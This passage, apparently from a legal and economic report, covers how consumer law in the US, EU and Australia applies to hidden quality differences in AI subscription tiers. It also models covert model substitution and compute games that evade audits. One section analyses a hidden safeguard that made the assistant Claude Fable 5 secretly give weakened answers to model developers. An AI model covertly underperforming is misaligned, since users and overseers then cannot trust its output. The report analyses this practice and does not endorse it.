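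Among consumer groups, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) wanted the FTC to withdraw the draft, calling it an overreach that served a political agenda. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputed the premise that removing bias from a system makes it less accurate.

Few of these critics oppose all FTC action against AI companies. Public Knowledge and its partners called the cases against Workado and similar sellers the right use of section 5, and the industry group ACT supported enforcement against companies that materially misrepresent what a product can do. Sayyed suggested limiting the theory to things an outsider can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. That limit would easily allow the theory to cover which model produced an answer,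 but not whether the answer was the best one possible.

Szóka and colleagues argued that the market needs no intervention because people can put the same question to several assistants and compare the replies. Comparing replies works for political slant, which readers can see, but not for a weakened answer in an otherwise normal conversation, which was the complaint about Claude Fable 5.

### The hidden Fable safeguard under the test

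An FTC case over Fable's invisible safeguard, brought in the week of the launch, would have been hard to decide. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard on an early page of a 319-page system card, and it affected only about 0.03 percent of traffic.

The FTC would first need to show that something was misleading. It would cite the launch post, in which Anthropic listed only the three visible safeguards. A reader would naturally take the list as complete and conclude that any intervention would be visible. On that reading, omitting the fourth, invisible safeguard made the post a half-truth. The FTC would have had a much weaker case if Anthropic had said nothing about safeguards, which is a problem for anyone who wants sellers to disclose more.

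Anthropic would reply that everything in the post was accurate. The company claimed parity with Mythos in more than 95 percent of sessions, and the hidden safeguard affected far too few sessions to make that claim false. If sessions average ten requests and every weakened answer fell in a different session, the safeguard would have affected 0.3 percent of sessions.

Anthropic and the FTC would then dispute what a reasonable buyer would have read. Anthropic would point out that those affected were organisations that build language models, whose staff read system cards, and that researchers had quickly found the passage. The FTC would answer that a customer choosing a product reads the launch post and perhaps the developer guide, and that a paragraph in a 319-page document is fine print that cannot correct a headline. It could add that it sued AT&T even though AT&T's bill notices and press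 release reached customers far more directly than a system card does.

The 0.03 percent figure matters most for materiality, because Anthropic could argue that almost nobody would choose a different assistant over a restriction they would never meet. The FTC's best reply is that a launch post may mislead every buyer who relies on it, and the figure leaves out those whose own answers were never weakened but who had reason to doubt them. Performance is a central characteristic of the product, so the agency could presume materiality. It would also argue that Anthropic chose to conceal the interventions because users would have acted differently if they had known about them.

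The FTC has the stronger argument here for buyers who develop language models. The safeguard was aimed at them, and few facts about an assistant could matter more to them than that it might secretly underperform at their work. The FTC's case is weak for everyone else. Someone who uses Fable to plan lessons lost only a reason for confidence in it, and the FTC would need surveys to show that ordinary subscribers care.

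The FTC could instead allege unfairness. Users could not avoid an intervention they could not see, and Sayyed argues generally that rival products do not help consumers when a practice is undisclosed and hard to detect. But the FTC would have to show substantial injury and weigh it against the benefits of the safeguard, including an earlier release. That would be difficult because so few requests are affected.

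The proposed statement would treat hidden limits inconsistently. In a footnote, the FTC exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. A hidden limit on help with hacking would therefore be exempt, while a hidden limit on help with building language models might not be, even though users would be equally unaware of both. Sayyed criticised the exemption for this inconsistency, arguing that the FTC should apply one rule to all undisclosed objectives unless it has evidence that consumers expect some of them.

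In practice the FTC would probably not have bothered, since Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible the day after the launch.

### Orders, rules and refunds

If the FTC wins or settles a case, it usually obtains an order against one company. The order often lasts twenty years and can forbid a claim, require a disclosure, and make the company keep records and write to its customers. It does not bind competitors, although their lawyers read it for guidance. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5 alone, but it can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company later breaks the order.

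For decades the FTC went straight to federal court under section 13(b) of the Act, which Fair (2019) describes as a power to ask a court to stop a violation, and persuaded judges to order refunds as well. In 2021 the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v FTC* that section 13(b) allows injunctions but not orders to repay money. The main route left for refunds in an ordinary section 5 case is slow. The agency must first obtain an order in its own proceedings, then sue within three years of the conduct and prove that a reasonable person would have known it was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that had published the relevant fact in a system card could contest that last point for a long time. AT&T's $60 million came from a suit under section 13(b), and the FTC would be in a weaker position to negotiate such a payment today.

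Paid subscriptions are a partial exception. Under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, anyone who sells an automatically renewing subscription online must clearly disclose all material terms before taking billing details, and the FTC can seek penalties and refunds from violators. In 2021 it used that law against the operators of MoviePass, who had sold cinema visits at "one movie per day" and, the agency alleged, obstructed the heaviest users. An AI plan's usage limit looks like the same sort of term, and perhaps so does the model the plan includes. The MoviePass operators settled, so this reading of the law remains largely untested, and it doesn't help people on free plans.

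The FTC needs a rule to bind a whole industry. The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 lets it write rules that define deceptive practices, but only after it has given advance notice, found that the practice is widespread, analysed costs and benefits and offered an informal hearing. The agency began work on its "click to cancel" rule for subscriptions in 2019 and adopted it in October 2024. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs. OpenAI replaced its main ChatGPT model several times while the FTC was preparing that rule, so a rule about tiers would have to use terms that still apply when models and plans change.

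A policy statement is quicker, but it isn't binding, and since 2024 courts have owed no deference to an agency's reading of its statute. Enforcement through individual orders also varies with the agency's leadership. In December 2025 the Commission set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, and PPC Land reported that the new draft cites this as evidence of care not to burden innovation. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions about their practices without accusing them of wrongdoing, as it did with seven chatbot companies in September 2025 in an inquiry about children's safety. Sayyed proposed using that power to find out what AI companies promise and what consumers expect. The FTC could also use it to ask how often a paying customer's request goes to a different model from the one on the plan page.

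### What the government can make a seller state

A disclosure rule compels companies to speak, so it must satisfy the First Amendment. In the leading case, *Zauderer v Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they could still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure. Under *Zauderer*, governments may require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they offer if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

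The Court showed the limits of *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. The Court also ruled against a requirement that unlicensed centres state that they were unlicensed. Although that statement was purely factual, California had required it in as many as thirteen languages and had not shown that the problem it addressed was more than hypothetical.

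Critics of the FTC's draft rely on both cases. They argue that a company required to announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy would be expressing an opinion it may not hold. Public Knowledge and its partners compare this to a rule on minerals from war zones, which a federal appeals court struck down because it made companies condemn their own products. They are more hopeful about requiring companies to publish system prompts, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation starts, because that text already exists and publishing it doesn't require anyone to take a side.

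The same reasoning favours identity notices. "Opus 4.8 wrote this reply" is a one-line fact about the seller's own product, taken from the seller's own records. The same is largely true of a usage limit stated in messages or hours, provided that the regulator lets the company explain why the figure varies. Change notices are a little harder to justify. The date of an update is a fact, but a company might reasonably dispute the judgment that the update made answers worse.

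Requiring companies to disclose accuracy figures carries the most legal risk. Public Knowledge and its partners think a duty to publish benchmark results might eventually survive a legal challenge, but that today's benchmarks are too flawed because many do not measure what their names suggest. For now, they would use benchmarks only to check companies' voluntary claims. A regulator that wanted to go further could lower the risk by requiring companies to report a specific result, such as "scored 71 percent on this test, on this plan, in October", instead of describing the product as "71 percent accurate", which its maker may sincerely think is false.

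## Consumer law in the European Union and Australia

European courts seldom object to laws that require sellers to state facts about their own products, so a European regulator faces less risk from constitutional challenges than the FTC does. It also has more specific laws to use. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 governs what sellers tell consumers, and the Digital Content Directive of 2019 governs what they must deliver. Each of the EU's 27 member states must write these directives into its national law. The AI Act of 2024, which contains the EU's main rules on the accuracy of AI systems, is a regulation and so applies directly in every member state.

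### Misleading actions and omissions

Article 6 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading actions. A seller breaks it by giving false information, or by presenting true information in a way that is likely to deceive the average consumer, if the deception is likely to change what the consumer decides. The information must concern a listed subject, such as the product's main characteristics, its price, the results a buyer can expect from using it, or the results of tests on it. A benchmark score can fairly be described as a test result, so advertising a cheap plan with the strongest model's score would probably break Article 6 and fail the FTC's test. Courts and authorities can also order a seller to produce evidence for its factual claims.

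Article 7 bans misleading omissions. A seller breaks it by leaving out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information, or giving it too late or too vaguely, also counts as an omission. The test depends on what buyers needed to know and does not use the FTC's distinction between half-truths and pure omissions. A seller who says nothing about accuracy therefore has a weaker defence than in the United States. A regulator still has to persuade a court that the average consumer would have chosen differently.

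A plan page that shows a product and its price is an "invitation to purchase", for which Article 7 lists information that always counts as material, starting with the product's main characteristics. The EU's Court of Justice does not seem to have decided whether a chatbot subscription's main characteristics include the model's name or its error rate. The case for the name is stronger, since sellers use it to explain why one plan costs more than another. Courts make some allowance for limited space and for information that the seller gives elsewhere, but limited space is a weaker excuse for a web page than for a radio advertisement, because the seller can easily add a row to a table.

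The directive protects only consumers, so developers who buy by the token and companies that buy seats for their staff have to rely on their contracts and national business law. The directive covers a consumer's decision to keep a product as well as the decision to buy it. Since 2022, consumers harmed by an unfair practice have also had a right to remedies such as compensation or a lower price, whereas an American subscriber cannot sue under section 5.

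### The dual quality rule

For years, shoppers in central and eastern Europe complained that familiar brands sold worse food there than in Germany or Austria. In 2019 the European Commission's research centre compared about 1,400 food products across 19 countries. It found that 9 percent had identical front labels but different recipes, and another 22 percent had similar front labels but different recipes. Later that year the EU added Article 6(2)(c) to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A seller now misleads consumers if it markets a good in one member state as identical to a good sold in others when the two differ significantly in composition or characteristics, unless legitimate and objective factors justify the difference.

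The dual quality rule does not clearly cover AI services, although a chatbot can also be offered in different versions under one name. The first obstacle is that the rule applies to a "good", while most of the directive applies to a "product", which it defines to include services. The 2019 amendments added digital services and digital content to the definition of "product" but used "good" in the dual quality rule, so a judge would probably doubt that the legislators meant the wider term.

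The rule also compares goods across countries, but free users in Prague and Munich normally get the same model. The differences that matter to them are between plans, or between times of low and high demand. Even if the EU extended the rule to cover services and plans, sellers could still justify differences by citing legitimate and objective factors. For food, the legislators' examples of these factors include national law and the availability or seasonality of raw materials. An AI company could compare a shortage of computing power to a shortage of raw materials, and it could defend a safety fallback even more easily.

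A regulator would do better with the general ban in Article 6. In 2017, before the special rule existed, the Commission advised national authorities that they could use the directive's general provisions against dual quality food. The same approach suits an AI service best when the buyer has picked a model by name, as the ChatGPT subscribers who selected GPT-4o did. If the seller has promised only a product name, the case is harder because the regulator would first have to show what an average consumer thinks that name covers.

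### What the seller must deliver

The Digital Content Directive applies after the sale. It covers digital services that consumers pay for, and those they receive in exchange for personal data that the seller uses for more than providing the service or obeying the law. Many users of free chatbots therefore have rights under it. The service must conform to the contract for as long as the contract runs.

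Article 7 of this directive requires the service to match the description, quality and functions in the contract, which normally includes what the seller told the buyer beforehand about the service's main characteristics. Article 8 sets a minimum that applies whatever the contract contains. The service must be fit for the usual purposes of its type and have the qualities and performance that are normal for that type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. Courts take the seller's advertising into account when they decide what is reasonable. The service must also match any trial version the seller offered before the sale.

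Both tests work well for a model's identity and usage limits. If the contract names a model or a number of messages, anyone with access to the seller's records can check whether the subscriber got it. Accuracy is harder to test because every chatbot sometimes invents facts and nobody has fixed an acceptable error rate, so a seller can argue that its chatbot's errors are normal for the type. Advertising raises the standard, so customers can hold a company to an error rate it publishes, while a company that publishes nothing has to meet only the vague norm. The substantiation doctrine in American law gives sellers the same reason not to publish error rates.

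Under Article 19 of the directive, a seller may alter a service during the contract beyond what is needed to keep it in conformity, but only if the contract allows such changes and gives a valid reason for them. The change must not cost the consumer anything extra, and the seller must tell the consumer about it clearly. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the seller must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email, and the consumer may end the contract free of charge within 30 days. This right to end the contract does not apply if the seller lets the consumer keep the unaltered service at no extra cost.

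### A cheaper model in month four

Suppose a subscriber pays €240 for a year of an assistant whose plan page names a large model. After three months, the company moves the plan to a smaller model that makes more mistakes, without changing the price or the product name.

The subscriber's position depends first on what the plan page promised. Because the page named the large model, the smaller one does not match the contract unless the company has validly changed the contract's terms. If the page had promised only "our latest models", the subscriber would have to argue that the service was now worse than normal for its type, and would probably lose because the smaller model might still beat most rivals.

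The contract probably reserves a right to change models, but Article 19 also requires it to give a valid reason. "We may change the service at our discretion" is hardly a reason. Retiring an old model because of a security flaw would be a much better one. Saving money is doubtful, since any seller could claim it at any time. Even if the company has a valid reason and gives proper notice, the subscriber can still leave, because the change made the service noticeably worse. A subscriber who leaves at once gets a refund for nine unused months at €20 each, or €180.

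Now suppose the company switches models without telling anyone, and the subscriber finds out at the end of month six. The change is invalid and the service has failed to conform for three months. The subscriber normally has to give the company a chance to restore the large model before taking any other step. If it refuses, the subscriber can end the contract and recover the price of those three months and the remaining six, again €180. The subscriber could instead stay and claim a lower price for the months in which the service fell short. If a year on the smaller model is worth €12 a month, the reduction is €8 a month for nine months, or €72.

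These figures assume that the subscriber notices the switch. The directive helps by requiring the company to prove that the service conformed during the period in question, but only after someone complains, and a few more wrong answers may not prompt a complaint. Giving notice invites cancellations, whereas a company that keeps quiet risks having to pay the same refund later to the few people who find out. Keeping quiet therefore costs less until regulators inspect the records or outsiders learn to recognise the switch.

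The American cases would look different under Article 19. Perplexity's subscribers allege a cut partway through a prepaid term, which is the situation the article was written for. OpenAI recorded its cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time only after making it, so in Europe it would have to argue that the loss was minor. People who missed GPT-4o would have a weaker case, because courts judge objectively whether a change made a service worse, and OpenAI could point to the replacement's higher scores. Monthly subscribers gain little from the article, since they can already leave at the end of the month, and free users can leave but have no payment to recover.

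### What the AI Act requires on accuracy

The AI Act requires fairly detailed disclosure of accuracy for high-risk systems, meaning AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and AI intended for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk unless its maker intends it for one of those uses. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August that year.

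| Provision | What the company must do | Who gets the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Supply instructions that state a high-risk system's purpose, capabilities, limits and tested accuracy | The business or public body that uses the system | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 15 | Keep a high-risk system suitably accurate throughout its life and declare the accuracy figures in the instructions | The same | The same |
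| Article 50 | Tell people they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious; mark generated content so that software can recognise it | Everyone | August 2, 2026, with a few months' grace for marking by older systems |
| Article 53 | Document a general-purpose model and its test results; inform firms that build on it; publish a summary of the training data | Authorities on request; firms that build on the model; the public gets only the summary | August 2, 2025; models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 |

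Consumers get less information than business buyers under the EU AI Act. Article 13 entitles an employer that buys software for sorting job applications to learn how accurate it was in testing and which foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate. Neither the applicants nor someone who pays for a chatbot at home has this right. Article 50 requires that chatbot users be told they are dealing with an AI system, but not which model they are using or when the model changes.

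Article 53 of the AI Act comes closest to covering the large language models behind the plans. Developers must give their test results to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. They must also give firms that build on a model, such as the makers of Cursor, enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The minimum list in the Act's annex includes the size of the context window but not test scores. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

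The law firm Goodwin (2025) described the AI Act and the EU's other recent digital laws as narrow by design, which is a fair account of how the Act treats chatbot subscribers. Its rules on high-risk systems could still be a model for a duty to consumers. They already provide for a document that gives buyers a system's accuracy, the metric used and the conditions that affect accuracy, but only for professional buyers, who can also hire someone to run their own tests.

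### Three Italian cases

So far, consumer law has done more than the AI Act to make chatbot companies tell people in Europe about errors. In June 2025 the Italian Competition Authority, which also enforces Italy's version of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, opened an investigation into the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It later opened investigations into the French developer Mistral and ScaleUp, a Turkish company that sells the chatbot service Nova AI. The authority suspected all three of telling users too little about hallucinations.

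DeepSeek's chat window carried the warning "AI-generated, for reference only", in English even when the conversation was in Italian. *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, the law firm BDK Advokati's reading of the opening notices, reports that the terms of use mentioned possible errors, also only in English. Users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage and follow a link under "Legal&Safety" to reach those terms. DeepSeek's homepage, sign-up page and login page had no warning, and Nova AI had none anywhere.

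The authority's legal theory matters more for tiers than the warnings do. It considered the risk of hallucinations essential to choosing between competing chatbots. It treated that choice as a decision under consumer law even when the user pays nothing, and cited Italian court rulings to that effect. It also considered that a person who wrongly believes the answers are reliable may later rely on them in decisions about health, money or law. On this theory an error rate would count as material information, although the authority never asked for one.

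DeepSeek answered that nobody in the industry has found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that it was already improving its data and letting the model look things up. The case ended in December 2025 with promises that GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, describes. DeepSeek promised to show a permanent banner in Italian under the box where users type, reading "Always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies". It also promised to add banners to the registration page and to conversations about legal, medical or financial matters, translate its terms into Italian, and do technical work to reduce hallucinations. It had 90 days to carry out these promises.

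The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced on April 30 that it had closed all three cases. Mistral and ScaleUp made similar promises about permanent warnings in Italian and clearer information before purchase or registration. The authority found no infringement and fined nobody. But Carlevaro reported in *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* that the promises are binding, and under Italian law the authority can fine a company that breaks them.

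A permanent banner in the user's own language is better than an English notice that answers are for reference only, but it addresses only half of the authority's theory. It may discourage people from trusting an answer too much. Because the warning applies equally to every chatbot and every tier, it cannot help people choose between DeepSeek and a competitor, or between a free plan and a paid one. Experiments can test whether such warnings change behaviour at all.

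The Nova AI case is more useful on tiers because it partly concerned which models users were getting. Nova AI gives users access to other companies' models through one app. According to BDK Advokati, ScaleUp sometimes named only ChatGPT and Gemini as the technologies it offered, and at other times added Claude and DeepSeek. It also sold paid subscriptions without giving detailed information about which versions they included. The authority objected that users could not judge what a paid plan added to the free one, or to the original chatbots. ScaleUp then agreed to describe each chatbot further and to make clear that Nova AI is a single interface to them and does not combine or process their answers.

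No other European regulator seems to have come so close to treating the model version as information that a subscriber needs. But the authority took this view when it opened the case, and it settled before a court had reviewed it. The agreement binds only ScaleUp. If the authority applied the same reasoning to OpenAI or Google, it could object to a plan table that lists "Auto model selection", or one that names a model without explaining when the service switches to a smaller one.

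The cases also exposed a dispute over which regulator had authority. The Italian communications regulator declined a request for its opinion, replying that DeepSeek was probably an intermediary service under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, which the communications regulator enforces. The competition authority disagreed, pointing out that the Digital Services Act leaves consumer law intact. According to BDK Advokati, the AI Act would not have required DeepSeek or ScaleUp to make any of these disclosures.

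### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation. The proposal, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would keep the substance of the directive, including the bans on misleading actions and omissions, and add rules on online practices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

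The new rules concern manipulative design, influencers, personalised prices, addictive features and contracts. The Commission does not list the quality or accuracy of AI services among the subjects it wants to address. Some of the subscription rules would still help buyers of AI plans. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a free trial could no longer turn into a paid plan unless the customer actively accepted it, and that companies would have to send reminders before renewal. These reminders would be a sensible place to mention that the model has changed since the last payment, although the proposal does not seem to require this.

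The proposal's definition of a transactional decision could matter more. It would confirm that continuing to use a service counts as one, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). The present directive already covers the decision to keep a product, but free users have no renewal date at which to make that decision. Under the new wording, a regulator could argue that a company misleads its free users each time they open an app whose model it has quietly downgraded.

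The proposal would also change enforcement. National authorities now enforce the directive, and for serious cross-border cases each country must allow fines of at least 4 percent of turnover in the member states concerned. Under the proposal, the Commission could investigate the widest infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. An AI company that sells the same plans in every member state is an obvious candidate for such a case.

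Some critics of the proposal want more regulation. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights objects that the Commission leaves people to protect themselves. Companies would have to let users turn off addictive features, but the Commission rejected having them off by default. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, where frustrating choices turned people against the rules. Her complaint is about addictive design, but a notice of a model change has a similar weakness, because it helps only subscribers who read it and then take the trouble to leave.

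### Australia's case against Microsoft

Australian law bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade. On October 27, 2025, the country's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued Microsoft over the way it added its AI assistant, Copilot, to Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million customers, making this the largest case so far over how a company described its AI tiers.

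On October 31, 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to the Personal and Family plans in Australia and raised the annual price from A$109 to A$159 for Personal and from A$139 to A$179 for Family. It used two emails and a blog post to tell subscribers with automatic renewal about the change. According to the ACCC, these messages gave customers the impression that their only options were to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel.

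Subscribers had a third choice, because Microsoft was offering "Classic" plans with the old features at the old price and without Copilot. Microsoft's messages left these plans out, and a subscriber could find them only by opening the account settings, selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately concealed the plans to keep more people on the more expensive ones. If all 2.7 million had renewed for a year at the new annual prices, they would have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million more than on the Classic plans.

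The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit the company gained or, if a court cannot work out the benefit, 30 percent of its adjusted turnover during the breach. Before any judgment, Microsoft told customers that they could keep their current plan or switch to the Classic plan and get a refund, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*.

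The Federal Court does not seem to have ruled on the ACCC's case by early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproven. In a separate private suit, the court rejected one man's claims about three Microsoft emails in late November, according to Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft*. Microsoft faces the same complaint as the ACCC's in Britain, where the competition regulator opened an investigation in July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*.

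The ACCC is alleging what the FTC would call a half-truth, since telling customers about two options implies that there are no others. It needs to show only that a cheaper tier existed and that many customers would have wanted to know about it, which makes the case simpler than a dispute about the quality or accuracy of Copilot's answers.

The Classic plan was also easier to discover than a switch to a cheaper model. Some customers clicked "Cancel", saw the plan and complained to the ACCC or posted about it on Reddit, and the ACCC credits them with alerting it to the plan. A subscriber whose assistant has moved to a cheaper model can check every page of the account settings and find no trace of the change.

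## Economic theory of hidden quality

Since 1970, economists have studied markets in which sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Their models help predict when sellers will disclose quality voluntarily and how sellers would respond to a law requiring disclosure.

### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how hidden quality can shrink or destroy a market. In his example, people selling used cars know whether their car is a lemon (a bad car), but buyers do not. The economist David Autor gave a numerical version in his lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (2004). A good used car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,600 to its owner, and a lemon is worth $1,000 and $800, so every sale could benefit both sides. If 40 percent of the cars are lemons, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay up to $1,600, just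 enough for the owners of good cars to sell. If half are lemons, the buyer will pay only $1,500, so the owners of good cars keep them and only lemons remain on sale.

When cars come in many grades of quality, each fall in price can drive the best remaining cars off the market until nobody trades. Akerlof therefore counted the loss of honest business as a cost of dishonesty, along with the money that cheated buyers lose.

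The closest parallel in AI is the market for access to open models, where a host that runs a heavily quantized copy can undercut one that runs the original. If buyers cannot tell the copies apart, the host running the original must compress its own copy to match the price or lose customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are less exposed because they have famous brands and subscribers who can leave every month. Autor lists brand names, warranties and independent testers among the usual private remedies, but a brand protects buyers only from faults they eventually notice.

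### Why good sellers should disclose without being told

In the lemons problem, good sellers cannot prove their quality. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analyzed the case where they can. Suppose four companies sell assistants that solve 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of tasks, and buyers would pay $20, $15, $10 and $5 a month for them if they knew these rates. If no company discloses its rate, buyers will pay the average, $12.50, for any of the assistants.

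| Companies still silent | What buyers pay a silent company | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| All four | $12.50 | The $20 and $15 companies |
| The $10 and $5 companies | $7.50 | The $10 company |
| The $5 company | $5 | Nobody |

Buyers judge companies that don't disclose their quality by the average of that group. The best companies therefore disclose, which lowers the average for the rest and gives the next best company a reason to disclose. Economists call this unraveling, and it can happen without a law requiring disclosure. The worst company can stay silent, but buyers will infer that it is the worst.

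Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, derived the result for a salesman who may withhold facts but cannot misreport them. Laws against false advertising roughly create that condition. He also assumed that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers can tell when a fact is withheld. Under these assumptions, buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", treating any missing fact as very bad news.

AI buyers do not seem to behave that way, since they subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini without seeing an error rate on the plan pages. If buyers in the example kept valuing every assistant without disclosures at $12.50, the companies whose assistants are worth $10 and $5 would never disclose, and customers of the $5 assistant would overpay by $7.50 a month.

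Proving quality also costs money. Suppose it costs each company $4 per subscriber. The top two still disclose, since even the $15 company keeps $11, more than it would get by staying silent. The $10 company would keep only $6, so it prefers to stay silent and get $7.50, as the worst company does. Cost is a better excuse for a small host than for OpenAI, which can spread the cost of a test over millions of subscribers, although it has to test again whenever it changes the model.

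Disputes over measurement make it easier for sellers to hide bad results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that if tests are sometimes inconclusive, a seller with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one whose test was inconclusive. Suppose half the assistants are worth $20 and half $10, and a quarter of all tests are inconclusive. Sellers publish good results, so one in five assistants without a published result is good, and buyers will pay $12 for any assistant without one. A seller with a bad result therefore gains $2 by staying silent, which gives it a reason to encourage arguments about whether benchmarks mean anything.

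Unraveling also requires quality to fall on a single scale from good to bad. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) estimated the highest accuracy that several small models could reach with ample computing. On a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 92 percent and Google's Gemma 4 E4B reached 85 percent. On questions from many academic subjects, the DeepSeek model reached 41 percent and Gemma reached 68 percent. Each developer could truthfully publish only the test on which its model scored higher, and a buyer who does not know which tests exist could infer nothing from the missing result. A regulator could restore some of the pressure to disclose by fixing a short list of tests and making sellers show a blank for any they skip, but buyers would still have to treat a blank as a bad sign.

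### Why a seller may make a worse version on purpose

A company can sell a weaker tier without deceiving customers. Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996) studies manufacturers that deliberately damage part of their output to sell it at a lower price. McAfee's *Pricing Damaged Goods* (2007) describes a Sharp DVD player that was the same machine as a more expensive model, with one control hidden.

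An invented example shows how buyers can benefit from a light version. A company could sell its assistant to 100 professionals who would each pay $100 a month and 100 students who would each pay $30. Leaving aside running costs, it earns most by charging $100 and selling only to the professionals. It then adds a light version, worth $40 to a professional and $25 to a student, and sells it for $24. To keep professionals from switching, it cuts the price of the full version to $83. Monthly revenue rises from $10,000 to $10,700, each professional saves $17, and each student gets an assistant worth $1 more to them than its price.

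The strategy works because professionals lose much more from the damage than students do. McAfee proved that the strategy is unprofitable when every buyer values the damaged version at the same fraction of the full one. If both groups valued the light version at half as much as the full one, the company could earn at most $8,000 from the two versions together.

Buyers can also lose when a company adds a lower-quality version. If students valued the full assistant at $60 and the light one at $50, a company selling only the full version would charge everyone $60. With both versions, it could sell students the light one for $50 and charge professionals $100 for the full one. Free and cheap AI plans usually have a better justification than deliberately degraded products, because a smaller model costs less to run.

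The strategy works only if professionals know that the light version is not good enough for them. A company therefore has its own reason to advertise the gap between its tiers, as OpenAI did when it compared Luna with Sol. It has less reason to show how its cheap tier compares with a rival's, and no reason to announce that it has degraded a plan people have already bought.

A company has more reason to degrade some tiers when it competes with its own customers. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a company that sells model access to other software firms and also sells its own applications. Giving rivals worse service wins customers for the company's applications but loses some revenue from access. The incentive to discriminate therefore grows with the profit margin on applications and shrinks as the price of access rises. Besanson also considers the case where a company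 withholds its top model from rivals, prompted by the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. For Anthropic, he sees the greatest risk in programming tools, where Claude Code competes with products built on Claude. His figures for particular companies illustrate his economic model and are not estimates of actual discrimination. He proposes that companies disclose how they route requests and who gets access to which tier.

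### When substituting a cheaper model pays

Akerlof's car owners know the quality of a car that already exists, but an AI company chooses the quality of its service again with every request, after the customer has agreed to pay. Economists call this problem moral hazard, in which one side can save money through a hidden action that harms the other. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to covert model substitution, where customers can see their bills but not how the seller produced the tokens.

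A seller interested only in money gains by substituting a cheaper model if

*saving per request > chance of detection × penalty.*

The penalty for secretly substituting a cheaper model includes refunds, fines and the lost future business of customers who leave. Suppose the promised model costs 10 cents per request to run and a cheaper one costs 3 cents, so each substitution saves the seller 7 cents. If customers or auditors detect one substitution in a thousand and the seller then refunds a $20 subscription, the expected penalty is 2 cents per substitution and cheating is profitable. At that detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed $70 to make cheating unprofitable.

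Enforcement can still work when detection rates are low, but the penalties must be large. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proposes that hosts commit to a record of their computation and that an auditor then check random parts of it. In a difficult case, where the record for a 70-billion-parameter model contains only one invalid piece, an audit catches the fraud 3 times in 161. The penalty must then be more than 53.7 times the gain if auditors check every request, and 537 times if they check a tenth. If the host saves 7 cents on a request, those penalties are about $3.80 and $38.

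Sellers are tempted to cheat by using too little computing under a flat subscription and too much under a price per token. *Test-Time Compute Games*, by Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, shows that sellers who charge for computing gain by using more of it even when the answers hardly improve. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) examines a method in which a model works through a problem several times and compares the results. A seller can run extra attempts and reorder them so that each looks necessary, and the resulting record is statistically indistinguishable from an honest one. An audit of the record has effectively no chance of detecting this, so no penalty based on such an audit would deter it.

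### Paying for results, showing the model and making sellers liable

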